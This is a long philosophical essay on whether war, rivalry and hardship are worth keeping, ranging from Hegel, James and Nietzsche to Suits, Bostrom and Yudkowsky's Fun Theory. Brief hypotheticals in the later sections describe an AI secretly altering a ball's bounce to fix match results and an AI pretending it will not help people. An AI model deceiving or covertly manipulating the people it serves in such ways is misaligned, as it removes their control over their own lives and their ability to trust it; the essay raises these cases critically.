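In his *Philosophy of Right* (1821), the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel denied that war is "an absolute evil". He thought it preserves the "ethical health of peoples" as wind keeps the sea from becoming foul. In a long peace, he argued, people settle into their separate trades and forget that they belong to anything larger. When preachers tell them that possessions don't last, everyone agrees but assumes that he will keep his own, until hussars arrive with sabres. In an earlier essay, *The Constitution of Germany*, Hegel wrote that a state shows its health in the commotion of war rather than in the quiet of peace.

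This view rests on Hegel's argument about what a state is for. If a state existed only to protect its citizens' lives and property, it would make no sense for it to ask them to give up both in its defence. Hegel thought citizens do have a duty to defend it, so it must be more than a means of protecting them, and war makes this plain. The political theorist Steven Smith argued in 1983 that Hegel's remarks on war are mainly an attempt to explain why anyone should willingly die for a state.

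But people who care only about safety can have a reason to fight. Suppose an invasion would kill 100 of a town's 1,000 people, and defending the town would kill 10. If everyone shares the risk equally, fighting cuts each person's chance of dying from 10% to 1%. Hegel's argument works better for a soldier whose commander sends him to certain death, though he might be dying for his children rather than the state.

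The claim about health is partly a prediction, and it hasn't held up well. Sweden last fought a war of its own in 1814, and its people don't seem to have stagnated. A Hegelian could answer that Sweden kept an army and had dangerous neighbours, but that would mean being ready to fight was enough and war itself wasn't needed.

Even Hegel didn't value fighting for its own sake. He called risking one's life "without value in itself", since robbers and murderers do it too, and thought courage gets its worth from the end it serves. According to *Hegel, History, Hostility*, early critics such as Karl Popper thought he glorified war, while later scholars read him as a pessimist describing states as they are. The later reading fits his doubts about a league of nations. He thought, as Schmitt did a century later, that a group needs someone to oppose, so a family of states would soon create an enemy.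 His remarks about stagnation are harder to read as mere description.

### What soldiers miss

J. Glenn Gray, an American philosopher who served in the Second World War, wrote about battle from the soldier's side in *The Warriors* (1959). He named spectacle, comradeship and a delight in destruction as its lasting attractions. He thought that a soldier in danger begins to think as "we" rather than "I", and can then face death with surprising ease because the group will go on. Gray believed that many veterans who had hated the war would still admit that this comradeship was a high point of their lives. A Frenchwoman who had been through the fighting told him years later, in a comfortable home, that she didn't want the war back but hadn't felt so alive since.

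Gray didn't regard comradeship as the best kind of human tie. Comrades lose themselves in the group, whereas friendship makes people more aware of themselves as individuals, and the bond between comrades often fades once the danger has passed. Comradeship also seems to depend more on shared danger than on having an enemy, since lifeboat crews have it too. The delight in destruction does need something or somebody to destroy, but it is the attraction of war that Gray found most disturbing.

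### Kant's quarrelsome trees

Immanuel Kant thought antagonism contributed a great deal to human progress, but he did not value it for itself. In his *Idea for a Universal History* (1784) he described people's "unsocial sociability", by which he meant that they need each other's company but each wants everything his own way. He compared them to trees in a wood, which grow tall and straight because each has to compete with the others for light. Without vanity, greed and the love of power, he thought, people would live as peacefully as the sheep they tend and would never develop their talents.

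Kant thought war worked in the same way, since its costs would eventually force states to accept a common law. In a passage that the philosopher Stephen Hicks sets beside Hegel's, Kant wrote that war was still indispensable at the stage human culture had reached. But in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) he complained that even philosophers had praised war as ennobling, and quoted a Greek saying that it makes more bad people than it takes away. Kant would have no reason to miss war if people could develop their talents and live under a common law without it, but Hegel would, because he thought the danger had to keep recurring.

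### The moral equivalent of war

William James, the American philosopher and psychologist, opposed war but thought other pacifists had failed to see why people love it. In *The Moral Equivalent of War* (James, 1910), he thought hardly any Americans would vote to replace their Civil War with a peaceful route to the same present, because the memory of it had become a sacred possession, yet none would vote to start another civil war to gain a similar possession.

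James thought war attracts people because they have inherited a love of fighting and glory from ancestors who lived by plunder. Telling them how horrible war is does no good, because the horror is part of the fascination. Militarists also fear a world with nothing hard in it, and James thought they were right to. He called courage, contempt for softness, putting aside private interests and obeying orders the martial virtues. People first acquired these through war, but he considered them "absolute and permanent human goods". Julius Seelye Bixler, in *Two Questions Raised by William James's Essay on ‘The Moral Equivalent of War’*, takes him to mean that they are worthwhile in themselves.

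James did not think war was permanent. He thought that states go to war for definite reasons, which prudence can check, and that modern weapons were making war absurd. If the martial virtues are lasting goods and war may end, people need another way to acquire them.

James proposed to conscript young men for a few years into an army against nature. They would work in coal mines and on fishing boats in December, build roads and tunnels, and wash dishes. The rich among them would learn how other people live, and all of them would come home tougher and proud of having done their share. The hardship would harm them less than it harms a labourer, because they would know when it would end.

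The Spectator's *The Military Spirit and Pragmatism* (1910) answered him within weeks, objecting that war would end only when people no longer sincerely disagreed about matters of principle. That is too pessimistic, since people in the same country disagree about such matters all the time and seldom kill each other over them.

### Would the substitute work?

James's plan would probably teach discipline, endurance and some concern for others. The Civilian Conservation Corps came close to it. Between 1933 and 1942 it employed about three million young American men, mostly to plant trees and build roads and parks, in camps run by army officers. The men had volunteered, and most badly needed the wages. Many were proud of the work for the rest of their lives. We can learn little from their experience about whether such service prevents war, and the United States was at war before the programme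 ended.

Courage is a harder case. The jobs on James's list were dangerous, and accidents in American coal mines killed more than 3,000 men in 1907 alone. Since then, engineers have made mining much safer. A government that cared about its conscripts would give them helmets and inspect the tunnels. The better it protected them, the less courage they would need, but it would be perverse to leave a mine dangerous to build the miners' character.

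The plan also lacks an opponent who adapts. A mountain can kill a climber, but it doesn't respond to his decisions. Taggart (2026), in *The Spiritual Equivalent Of War*, objects that people shouldn't treat nature as an enemy to conquer, and recommends an inner struggle with the ego and the fear of death. That struggle might well produce courage and honesty, but each person undertakes it alone, and it produces no public works such as roads. Hegel would say that neither substitute puts the state's existence at risk, so neither could show citizens what he wanted them to see.

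How much this matters depends on whether all of James's virtues are worth having. Obedience surely isn't good in every setting, since prison camp guards can be very obedient. Hegel thought courage gets its worth from the end it serves, and that seems true of obedience too.

The philosopher George Herbert Mead (1929), in *National-Mindedness and International-Mindedness*, returned to James's puzzle about the Civil War but focused more on national unity than on toughness. Having a common enemy is an easy way for a nation to feel united. *A Call to Arms?*, an article on James's essay, traces this idea through the Cold War and quotes the critic Randolph Bourne's 1918 remark that "war is the health of the state". Bourne, unlike Hegel, meant it as an accusation. If people treasure the unity that war brings, sending their sons to wash dishes, as James proposed, may not replace it, because that work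 gives them no common enemy.

### Two kinds of strife

In "Homer's Contest", a short essay of 1872, Friedrich Nietzsche admired the Greeks for keeping rivalry but changing what rivals did to each other. He began with their cruelty, citing Alexander the Great, who dragged the defender of Gaza alive behind a chariot. Nietzsche thought the Greeks never lost this appetite for destruction but redirected it.

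Nietzsche took the idea from Hesiod's *Works and Days*, a poem about farming from around 700 BC. Hesiod describes two kinds of Strife. One causes wars, and nobody loves her. The other gets a lazy man to work when he sees his neighbour growing rich, and sets potter against potter and singer against singer. Nietzsche noticed that Hesiod credits this good Strife with envy and resentment, which a modern reader would expect to belong to the bad one. The same feelings that make a man want to destroy his rival can make him want to outdo him, if his city gives him games, theatres and law courts to do it in. Nietzsche thought each success then provoked another. In Acampora's (2003) translation, "every great virtue sets afire new greatness".

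Killing a rival ends the contest with him, so a lasting contest needs losers who survive to compete again. It also needs winners who can still be beaten. The Athenians could vote to banish a citizen for ten years, a practice called ostracism, which is usually explained as a protection against tyrants. Nietzsche thought its original purpose was to restart the contest by removing a man whom no one else could match. Hermitary's *Nietzsche on Homer* quotes his claim that the Greeks want "as a protection against the genius, another genius". His warning example is Miltiades, whose victory over the Persians at Marathon left him without an equal in Athens. Miltiades then used the fleet to pursue a private grudge against the island of Paros, failed, and died in disgrace.

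Ostracism is hard on the person exiled, who is sent away only for winning. There are gentler ways to keep one competitor from dominating. In Nguyen's thought experiment, he turns down racquetball lessons so that his games with his wife will stay close, and a sports league can give the weakest team first choice of new players. But Nietzsche's general point is a good one. Someone who values the contest, unlike a conqueror who wants to rule everybody forever, has a reason to limit what any winner can take from it.

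The Greeks are poor evidence that contests prevent wars. Their cities fought each other constantly, and Arendt thought their rivalry had poisoned them. James retells the story of Melos, a small island that wanted to stay neutral in the war between Athens and Sparta. The Athenians had celebrated drama competitions at home, but they still killed the men of Melos and enslaved the women and children.

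### Does courage need real danger?

If courage requires danger, a world without danger would have no courage, even if people found good substitutes for everything else war provides. G. E. Moore discussed this problem in *The Ideal*, where he classed courage and compassion as mixed goods. Each involves awareness of something bad, such as a threat or another person's pain, but can still be very good as a whole.

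Moore nevertheless denied that an ideal world would have to contain anything bad. He argued that a person's attitude to an imagined evil has the same valuable element as his attitude to a real one. When the evil is real, Moore saw no reason to doubt that it always outweighs this value. On this view, nobody should want people to suffer so that others can pity them.

This is fairly convincing for compassion. An audience that weeps for Willy Loman feels something like real pity, and no actual salesman has to lose his job. Courage is harder to get from imagination, because a man who pictures a burning house from his armchair isn't being brave. He has to believe he is in danger, though the belief can be false. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends is just as brave if the grenade turns out to be a dud.

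An ideal world could therefore have courage without danger if its people wrongly believed they were in danger. Moore ranked deceived enjoyment last, so he would be unlikely to welcome this, and a world that tricked people into thinking they might die would be a poor ideal.

Where many people face real danger, some of them will almost certainly come to harm. Danger is only a chance of harm, so one mountain rescuer can face it for a whole career and always come home safe. But if 1,000 people each face a 1% risk of death, the chance that they all survive is about 1 in 23,000.

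It seems better to give up Moore's strict standard and consider cases where less is at stake. It takes courage to admit a mistake in public, sing alone or play someone who will probably beat you. Embarrassment and defeat are real evils, but it is hard to believe that stage fright always outweighs the courage of overcoming it. Even if the highest courage requires a risk of death, it would not require war, since firefighters and mountaineers also take that risk.

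### People who never agreed to fight

Suppose Gray's veterans told him the truth, and some men find nothing else in life as good as battle. If two armies of volunteers fought on an empty island, Nguyen's defence of games might apply to them, since each side would be giving the other the struggle it came for. But real wars take place where people live, and a family hiding in a cellar gets nothing it wanted from either side.

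Including these people changes the total. Suppose 2,000 soldiers each gain 10 points from a war, and 500 villagers each lose 100. The soldiers gain 20,000 points and the villagers lose 50,000, so the war is bad on balance. If the soldiers loved it three times as much, they would gain 60,000, and the total would be positive.

But the villagers would still have the same complaint. The loser of a tennis match wanted the struggle and had some chance of winning, whereas the villagers had no part in the contest, so the soldiers' enjoyment gives them no reason to accept what happened to them. It may even make things worse, if their houses were burned to provide that enjoyment.

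Some of war's admirers saw that the treatment of civilians mattered. Kant wrote in 1790 that war can have something sublime about it if armies keep order and respect the rights of civilians, and Hegel thought modern war should spare families and private life. But more civilians than soldiers died in the Second World War, and many of the soldiers were conscripts who faced prison or worse if they refused to fight.

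The evidence in war's favour also comes from people who survived it. Those who died in battle can't say whether it was the best time of their lives. Only survivors and heirs could have taken part in James's imaginary vote about the Civil War, which killed more than 600,000 people. An adviser like Railton's, who knew what was coming, might tell a few people to go to the battle, but would tell almost everyone in the villages nearby to stop it.

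Even the war on the empty island wouldn't last long if everyone in it remained free to leave. Most men would go home when they had had enough, as boxers do. An army has to stop its soldiers from doing this, and both the sacrifice Hegel praised and the closeness Gray remembered depend partly on nobody being able to leave.

### Would a conqueror want war on reflection?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the internet forum LessWrong, argued in *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* (April 2026) that if an AI carried out the idealised wishes of a single aggressive ruler, the result would probably be a world full of flourishing people. He was comparing this with an empty universe, or with one that an AI had shaped around inhuman values, and didn't claim that Putin's idealised wishes would be as good as anyone else's. A reader pointed out that CEV is Yudkowsky's term for the combined idealised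 wishes of humanity, so one man's would only be his extrapolated volition.

Habryka's main reason was that dictators do most of their harm to stay in power. They have to buy off allies and crush rivals whatever they would personally like, and a ruler who was completely secure could stop. He also thought that people exaggerate the wickedness of foreign leaders, and that reaching the top takes competence much more than cruelty. Putin has friends, and presumably loves some people and finds some things beautiful. If Putin still wanted countries to conquer, the AI could design opponents for the purpose, and Habryka guessed that these would be too specialised to suffer.

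Under that guess, there would be no unwilling victims, but the conqueror might not be satisfied. A chess player can be disappointed to learn that his opponent was a program, and a man who wants others to submit to him may care a great deal whether they are real. Habryka accepted that some people would want real victims even after reflection, but thought such people were very rare and was more than 90% confident that Putin isn't one of them.

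Readers raised several objections. Some people seem to enjoy frightening others for its own sake, and admiration alone wouldn't satisfy them. Habits a ruler learned in order to survive may also have become part of what he wants. Stalin's paranoia helped him keep power, but it isn't clear that he could have put it aside once he was safe. A religious zealot who wants sinners to burn might go on wanting it after he stopped believing in God. One reader thought ancient Greeks might still want, on reflection, to die gloriously in battle, contrary to Arbital's prediction.

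Another worry was that Putin wouldn't reflect at all. Habryka replied that a competent man with centuries ahead of him would surely choose to become more intelligent. But he could become more intelligent without ever questioning his values, as many intelligent people do now. One reader would prefer an empty universe to a paradise in which a single person suffered the worst possible torture for as long as possible, so to him even a mostly benign result could be worse than nothing.

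A reply on the same forum in May, *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, argued that the result depends on the order in which a person learns things and changes himself. If Hitler first learned enough economics, sociology and psychology, he might see that he had blamed the Jews for things they hadn't caused. If he first gained the power to alter his own mind, he might use it to make sure that nothing he learned later could weaken his hatred. The reply offered a guess that between 5% and 50% of people would value the suffering of others even after reflection. One commenter put the share with more sadism than empathy at about 1%, and another thought that fewer than 5% would want suffering on a large scale. None of them had any data, and little is known about the true figures.

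Another commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky's idea of spread already covers the problem of order, since the AI should give little weight to wishes that could turn out either way. But that rule is part of a procedure for combining everyone's wishes. No such rule restrains a ruler whose AI simply obeys him, and he can choose what to learn first.

The reply concluded that idealising a group would be safer, because decent people would ask for everyone to be treated well and indifferent people might not bother to object. Sadists and would-be conquerors would object, but if the group included the people they wanted to conquer, almost all of those people would strongly and clearly wish to be left alone.

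## A world in which nothing has to be fought for

Most people would be glad to see the end of war, poverty, illness and dull work. But continuing to remove hardships might eventually produce a world in which no one had to try hard at anything. Several philosophers have imagined such a world in detail. This applies the substitution test to the whole of life, because machines supply everything that people used to get by struggling. If people there still wanted to struggle, they would have to want it for some reason other than what it produces.

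### Suits's utopia

In *The Grasshopper*, Bernard Suits defines playing a game as voluntarily overcoming unnecessary obstacles. Near the end of the book, he imagines people who can have a house or a yacht just by wishing for it. They have no mental troubles, so nobody needs comforting, and there are no wrongs to put right. Scientists have already discovered everything there is to know. Suits thinks even art would disappear, because artists draw on people's hopes and frustrations. He concludes that only game-playing would be left to do, and that it is therefore the ideal of human existence.

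Two of Suits's characters get bored with having everything. John Striver takes up carpentry and builds a house, though he could have had one by wishing. William Seeker works out a scientific truth that he could have looked up. Both choose an inefficient method for the sake of the activity, so Suits counts them as playing games.

This argument is a weaker defence of games than it looks, and an even weaker defence of rivalry. People in Suits's utopia could listen to music, walk by the sea or talk to their friends, and none of these needs an obstacle. A safer conclusion would be that any effort they made would be optional. It also wouldn't follow that games are the best thing people do. If nobody were ill, nobody would perform surgery, but that wouldn't make golf a finer activity than surgery. Striver and Seeker also have no opponents, so a whole population could live as they do and never compete.

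López Frías (2025) reports in *Games as Windows and Remedies to Modern Society* that Suits called games "clues to the future". López Frías thinks present-day society has moved in the opposite direction. It uses the competitive form of games to distribute jobs and status, so people compete all the time, but for the prizes rather than for the sake of playing.

Suits doubted that his utopia would last. The Grasshopper has a vision in which people like Striver and Seeker decide that a life of games isn't worth living. They persuade themselves that hand-built houses are better than machine-built ones and that solved scientific problems need solving again. They turn other people against the machines and finally ban them. Eventually, everybody believes that carpentry and science are necessary for survival. If someone could convince them that they were playing games, they would feel that their lives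 had been for nothing.

Suits thought people might need their efforts to matter, and that they might deceive themselves to meet that need. The deception is only partial, because once the machines are gone, a family without a carpenter really will be cold in winter. These people have forgotten only that somebody chose the arrangement and that they could undo it.

### When machines are better at leisure too

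John Danaher, a philosopher who works on technology and law, treats Suits's utopia as a serious proposal in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He would be happy for machines to take people's jobs, because he thinks most jobs are bad for the people who do them. He is less happy about machines also curing diseases and making discoveries, because people would then lose the link between what they do and the good that happens in the world. He calls this loss the severance problem.

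One response is to upgrade people until they can keep up with the machines. Danaher sees the attraction but thinks it would be risky, and that upgraded people might still compete for work. He prefers what he calls a virtual utopia, in which people spend their lives on games and other low-stakes pursuits, which needn't take place inside a computer. He accepts that people would give up some achievements, such as curing a disease, but thinks they could still develop skills, make friends, and be brave or generous.

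Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) goes further, describing a world in which machines also make leisure activities unnecessary. A person who wants to be fit can take a pill, and one who wants to know Greek can have the knowledge put into his head. Studying from a textbook would then make sense only for someone who wanted to study. Everyone's leisure would be like that of the tennis players in the opening example, who could have got their fitness from a pill and their good mood from something else.

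People in Bostrom's world could also change their own feelings. If a life without challenge bored them, they could remove the boredom. One critic of Yudkowsky's essays on Fun Theory has said he would rather have an AI alter his brain so that he never got bored than have the AI rearrange the universe to keep a monkey's brain entertained.

In the same way, they could remove the wish to beat other people. Fredericks advises people to reduce their exclusionary desires. She holds them responsible for these desires to the extent that the desires reflect their value judgements and they could revise them by reasoning. Her advice is hard to act on at present. If a tablet could remove such desires in ten minutes, anyone who still wanted to come first would have chosen to, and would have to explain why.

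Bostrom distinguishes natural purposes from artificial ones. A natural purpose is one a person has anyway, such as feeding his children. An artificial purpose is one he takes up to have something to do, such as running a marathon. Machines threaten natural purposes because they can usually do what needs doing. They can't take over an artificial purpose if the person has defined it as something to do by his own efforts, as when his goal is to run the marathon himself.

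Bostrom thinks some natural purposes would survive too, because they depend on other people or on the past. Suppose a woman promised her dying father that she would sing at his grave every year. She didn't make the promise to give herself something to do, and a machine couldn't keep it for her, even if it sang better than she does.

Rivals seem to have both artificial purposes and purposes they didn't invent. Getting a ball over a net is clearly artificial. But if an old friend has been looking forward all week to playing you, he has given you a reason to turn up that you didn't invent. A machine could play him instead, but he wants to play you. Old rivals would therefore be less likely to lose their purpose to Bostrom's machines than people who take up a sport to fill the time. But the same is true of old friends who sing together, so this advantage comes from wanting a particular person's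 company rather than from wanting to defeat him.

People often want things partly because a friend wants them. It would therefore be too harsh on most friendships to call the friend's wish for a match artificial, though one might suspect that two players who each want it only because the other does have no real reason to play.

### Challenge and help in Yudkowsky's Fun Theory

Yudkowsky wrote most of his Fun Theory essays in December 2008 and January 2009. He wanted to answer a complaint, made by George Orwell and others, that nobody has managed to describe a utopia where an ordinary person would want to live. *Fun Theory*, an overview of the subject, allows that people might drop some of their values on reflection, such as bloodlust. It names curiosity and the love of learning as values to keep, and treats challenge as one of the many things a good life requires.

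Yudkowsky considers a prophecy that machines will do all the work while people play computer games. He argues that people will then want programs to help with the difficult parts of the games, and that it will seem wasteful for one programmer to make games harder while another makes them easier. Taken to its conclusion, this reasoning leaves a person staring forever at a message that he has won. Yudkowsky concludes that we should get rid of bad work to make room for good work, rather than try to get rid of work altogether.

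He doesn't think struggle is always worth keeping. Someone might spend twenty years looking for a cure for cancer, learning a great deal and making friends along the way. If an alien then offered her the cure for thirty dollars, he thinks she should buy it at once, because one patient's suffering outweighs all the satisfaction she would get from finding it herself. But curing cancer is a goal that people can complete. For the long run, he wants goals that are good to pursue as well as good to reach.

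Yudkowsky's example of such a pursuit is a race. It matters to him that the other runners are real, that he could lose, and that he runs on his own strength instead of pressing a button marked "Win". He adds that a race between robot cars would be a purer contest between their designers than a footrace is between runners, since no runner designed his own leg muscles. When a reader objected that the designers hadn't designed their own brains either, Yudkowsky replied that he had said "purer", not "pure".

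Yudkowsky is clear here that he wants opponents, but his reason applies to more than competition. He also wants the person he loves to be real, even if he could never tell the difference, because he thinks people are entitled to care about the world outside their heads. Many people draw the same lesson from Nozick's experience machine. Caring about what is real explains why someone who wants to race needs real opponents, but not why anyone should want to race when they could run together.

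In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky asks how a powerful AI could help people without taking over their lives. He compares this to the law, where a main reason judges follow precedent is to keep the law predictable so that people can plan. He would like an AI to do something similar, by giving people a world with better rules that are stable and understandable, and then leaving them to run their own lives. Gravity is a stable rule of this kind, and because it doesn't adapt to anyone's needs, people who build aeroplanes plan around it instead of praying to it.

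He uses a story about money to explain what he wants to avoid. An AI ensures that you end up with at least $1,000,000. It predicts that you will earn $999,750, so it gives you $250. You seem to have earned 99.975% of your fortune. But if the AI had predicted that you would do nothing, it would have given you the whole million, so your work made no difference to how much you ended up with. Suppose instead that the AI gives everyone a flat $1,000,000 whatever they do. You earn your $999,750 and finish with $1,999,750. This AI has given you 4,000 times as much but has interfered less, because every dollar you earned added to your total.

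The same problem could arise in tennis. Suppose an AI wants every player to win half his matches and secretly alters the bounce of the ball to make sure of it. A player who practises all winter wins half, and so does one who doesn't practise at all. Both may have many close, exciting matches, but neither has any influence over how often he wins. An AI that gave everybody better rackets and then left them alone would do far less damage. Online games come fairly close to fixing the results, since they pair people with equals and most players win about half the time. But a player who improves at these games is still rewarded with better opponents.

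A reader objected that people could never feel they were steering their own lives while a much cleverer AI stood by, able to decide everything. Yudkowsky's fixed rules partly answer this objection, if people can trust the AI to keep to them. He also recognised that people who believe help will always come may stop trying, as some children do when their parents have put a hundred million dollars in a trust fund. He considered having the AI pretend that it wouldn't help, but thought people could reasonably object to the deception.

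### Removing the pain

In *Three Worlds Collide*, a novella that Yudkowsky published online in early 2009, a human spaceship meets two alien species. One of them, the Babyeaters, believes it is right to eat most of its own children. The other, the Superhappies, got rid of suffering long ago. They can't bear to let it continue in humans, especially in children, who never agreed to it. They are much more powerful than humans and propose a bargain. Humans would no longer feel pain, embarrassment or the misery of failed love affairs, and they would take on a harmless version of the Babyeaters' wish to eat babies. In return, the Superhappies would acquire some human tastes, such as humour.

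The story has two endings. In the one Yudkowsky calls normal, humanity accepts. In the one he calls true, the crew blow up a star to cut the Superhappies off from Earth, killing 15 billion people who live near it.

According to *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis*, a page on the fan wiki All The Tropes, one of the most common reactions was to prefer the normal ending. This tells us little about whether those readers valued pain and struggle, because someone could value romantic misery highly and still not think it worth 15 billion lives. The story also combines the loss of pain with two things people might hate more, a new taste for eating babies and a bargain imposed by aliens. One reader suggested that if humans controlled their own alteration, they might have more in common with their former selves.

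A reader of *Three Worlds Decide*, the chapter that leads up to the two endings, proposed that the Superhappies switch pain off by default but let anyone switch it back on. This would protect children, and adults could keep pain if they thought it was worth having. But making pain optional would also change what it was like. A marathon runner in her last mile has to endure her aching legs or stop running. If she could turn the ache off and keep running, she would need a different kind of will to endure it, closer to that of someone refusing an anaesthetic. Some people might admire that more, while others would find it silly.

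David Manheim, who had argued that the tensions between people's values give life meaning, said in the discussion of his first post that conflict matters only if it also involves limits and pain. He thought Fun Theory overlooked this. By pain, he and Rachum mostly meant the discomfort of being told no, and they were not recommending trauma. They described a teenager who gets one tailor-made virtual challenge after another. Each feels deeply meaningful, and nobody ever tells her she can't do something. Her parents' refusals would have hurt, but would also have shown her that somebody cared enough to set limits.

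The reader who had defended CEV against Manheim replied that Yudkowsky already makes this point, citing *Three Worlds Collide*, where people lose their conflicts and romantic struggles in the bad ending. Manheim answered that Yudkowsky had made different points in different places and that the Fun Theory essays didn't make this one clear.

Manheim is right about pain but not about limits. The essays call for races you might really lose and a world whose rules won't change to suit you, and both impose limits. The essays are much more cautious about pain. In one of them, *Serious Stories*, Yudkowsky observes that nobody can write a good story in which nothing hurts, but he is inclined to remove at least the pain that breaks people. Manheim doesn't want people to break either, so the two may not disagree much.

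A limit can also hardly hurt. Chess players can't take back a move, and few of them suffer from this. For them to care about the game, a bad move has to make them lose something they want. If losing never disappointed them, it would be hard to believe they had wanted to win, so some disappointment probably has to stay. But nobody has shown that a day of disappointment makes for a better match than five minutes of it.

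### Growing potatoes by hand

Suppose machines deliver free food to everybody's door, but Ruth still spends 200 hours a year growing potatoes with a spade. If she does it because hers taste better, she will stop once the machhines' potatoes taste as good. If she does it because she likes digging, she is playing a game in Suits's sense, since she prefers the slow method for the sake of the activity.

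But Ruth may want potatoes that she grew herself. The machines can't supply those, so digging is the quickest way to get what she wants. Suits would call this a game too, as he did with Striver's house, but Ruth could say that the digging isn't an unnecessary obstacle. Whichever description is right, it matters who grew the potatoes because she decided that it should.

Ruth's great-grandmother grew potatoes because her family would otherwise have gone hungry, and when blight destroyed the crop, the family went hungry. If blight destroys Ruth's crop, she will be annoyed and eat potatoes grown by the machines. She can make failure matter more by resolving to eat only what she grows. She could easily break that resolution in February, so she might order the machines not to give her food until spring. She could then starve, as people did in the past.

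Even so, Ruth would differ from her great-grandmother in having arranged the danger that gives her a reason to grow food. If she fell ill in January and couldn't dig up her store, her friends would bring her soup, and they would think it mad to let her die for the sake of her hobby. They would probably be right, even if she protested. Her great-grandmother's neighbours would also have brought soup, if they had any, but they wouldn't have thought she was being silly.

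Ruth also has less freedom to use her intelligence than her great-grandmother had. One of Yudkowsky's readers gave up an online game when he noticed that a very efficient way of doing something counts as an invention in real life but as cheating in a game. If Ruth's great-grandmother had thought of a better plough, she would have been delighted to use it. Ruth has to decide whether her rules allow one. If she keeps allowing improvements, she will eventually reinvent the machines, but any limit she sets will be arbitrary. Chess players avoid this problem because they share a set of old rules and can be as ingenious as they like within them. Someone who makes up rules alone, and can change them at any time, will find it harder to take them seriously.

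Other people can help with this. Suppose Ruth enters her potatoes in the village show, where Owen has won for six years running. She chose to enter, but she can't control how good Owen's potatoes are, and she can't convince herself that they are smaller than they are. Owen is as real an obstacle to her as the weather, but nobody goes hungry if he wins.

In a world where people can have almost anything arranged to suit them, an opponent is something they haven't arranged. This is a better argument for competition than most of its defenders give. Ruth could set up a machine to grow rival potatoes to any standard she liked, but she would know that she could lower the standard, which she can't do with Owen. The argument has limits, since blight also gets in her way, and so would a partner who disagreed with her about how to grow potatoes. But unlike these, an opponent who wants to win looks for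 whatever Ruth finds hardest and does it.

Stakes that people set for themselves seem able to replace stakes imposed on them, at least for people who wanted something to strive against. One reader of the Fun Theory essays loved real fights but gave them up when he became a father because he no longer thought the risk was acceptable. He started fighting in an online game instead. He found it a poor substitute but better than nothing, and many people would settle for that.

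Stakes that people choose for themselves won't satisfy someone who wants other people to need her. A firefighter with twenty years of training may badly want to save somebody from a burning house. If there are no more fires, she can race other retired firefighters up ladders, but she won't be saving anyone. In his 1982 paper "Sticky Wickedness", Suits warned against turning life's serious goals into goals for a game. Players care about a game's goal mainly because it lets them use their skills. López Frías explains the point by saying that a firefighter who took that attitude to fires might start one. We can sympathise with the retired firefighter for losing a role that made her life matter, but her loss is no reason to want houses to burn.

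People might also agree to make stakes real for each other, as in the vision that troubled Suits. If one generation bans the machines, its children will grow up needing carpenters and farmers, and their work will matter in the way that Ruth's doesn't. But they could then die in a hard winter because their parents wanted life to feel meaningful, and they could object, like the villagers in a war between volunteers, that they never agreed to that risk.

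### Keeping what already exists

Another reason to keep contests in a world of plenty holds even if something could replace them. G. A. Cohen, a socialist political philosopher, set it out in "Rescuing Conservatism" (2011). Suppose a college owns a fine old library worth 10 on some scale, and could knock it down to build one worth 11. Someone who wants as much value as possible should agree, and should agree again the next year when an architect offers one worth 12. Cohen thought that a person who would do this values only the amount of value in the library, rather than the library itself.

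Cohen held that people have a reason to keep a valuable thing because it is that particular thing, even when they could replace it with something better. A replacement that is better enough can outweigh this reason. He also thought people may cherish something because of its place in their own lives, as they might keep a worn-out chair. He disliked the attitude that everything in the world is material to be improved.

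Suppose an AI offers a chess club a new cooperative pastime. It has tested the pastime carefully and can promise that the members will enjoy it 10% more than chess, with nobody losing. On Cohen's view, they can refuse without making a mistake, because they already have something valuable and would like to keep it. They needn't claim that chess is better or that the AI has left something out of its calculation.

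But Cohen's argument protects only what is valuable, so it can't show that contests are valuable. He said he wasn't conservative about justice, so his argument doesn't protect feuds, or contests that wrong the people in them, as Hussain thinks the physics department's contest for tenure does. The argument also applies most naturally to particular things. It gives members a reason to keep their club, and Glasgow a reason to keep its football rivalry if the rivalry is good on balance, but it gives a child who has never competed no reason to start.

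Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law and morality, argued in *The Practice of Value* (2003) that some values exist only because people have at some time kept up a practice that supports them. Before there was opera, nobody could write a good opera or recognise one. Raz thought such a value can outlast its practice, but that people usually lose access to it when the practice dies. If everyone stopped playing chess, Kasparov's games would still be brilliant and libraries would still hold the printed moves, but after a few generations perhaps hardly anyone could see why the games were brilliant. Someone listening to a recording of an Ammassalik song duel today may be unable to tell a devastating insult from a feeble one.

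Raz's view matters to anyone who plans to idealise human values first and decide what to keep afterwards. If a practice lapses while people are reflecting, they may no longer be able to judge it, which is a reason to keep most contests going in the meantime. The same reasoning applies equally to choirs, barn-raising and new kinds of game that nobody has yet learned to appreciate, so it gives competition no advantage over other practices.

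### The reversal test

People tend to prefer what they already have. In 1989 the economist Jack Knetsch gave some students a coffee mug and others a bar of chocolate, and then let them swap. About 90% of each group kept what they had. When he gave a third group a free choice, they divided almost equally, so taste alone can't explain why so few of the others swapped.

Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a way to detect this bias in "The Reversal Test" (2006). Suppose somebody objects to making people less competitive than they are now. We ask whether it would be good to make them more competitive. If he objects to that too, he must believe that people are already about as competitive as they ought to be. That would be quite a coincidence, because the level is a product of evolution and history, which don't aim at anyone's good. Bostrom and Ord think he has to explain the coincidence.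 He might be able to, for example by arguing that any change may be disruptive or dangerous, which they accept.

They add a second version of the test for people who think they have such an explanation. It can be adapted to rivalry as follows. A chemical gets into the water supply and will gradually make everybody more competitive. Doctors cancel the effect with a permanent treatment, and most of us would probably think this reasonable. Years later the chemical disappears, and people will slowly become less competitive than they were at the start unless the doctors undo the treatment.

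Suppose a medical treatment had removed people's wish to compete. Anyone who would choose not to reverse it has accepted a less competitive humanity, and should ask why he objected when someone proposed that directly. A tennis player who would ask the doctors to reverse it, so that he could want to beat his friend again, has a better claim to value that wish for its own sake.

We can also imagine people who had never known rivalry and ask whether they would introduce it. They surely wouldn't introduce war, or a rule that only one of two good physicists can keep her job. Tennis is harder to predict. They would probably decline to play if someone described it as an afternoon of trying to make a friend fail. But people who had never heard music might also decline to sit still for two hours while others drew bows across strings, and we wouldn't conclude that music is worthless. Raz would say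 that the people without rivalry can't yet see what is good about tennis. Their refusal would be better evidence against its value if they had played for a few months first.

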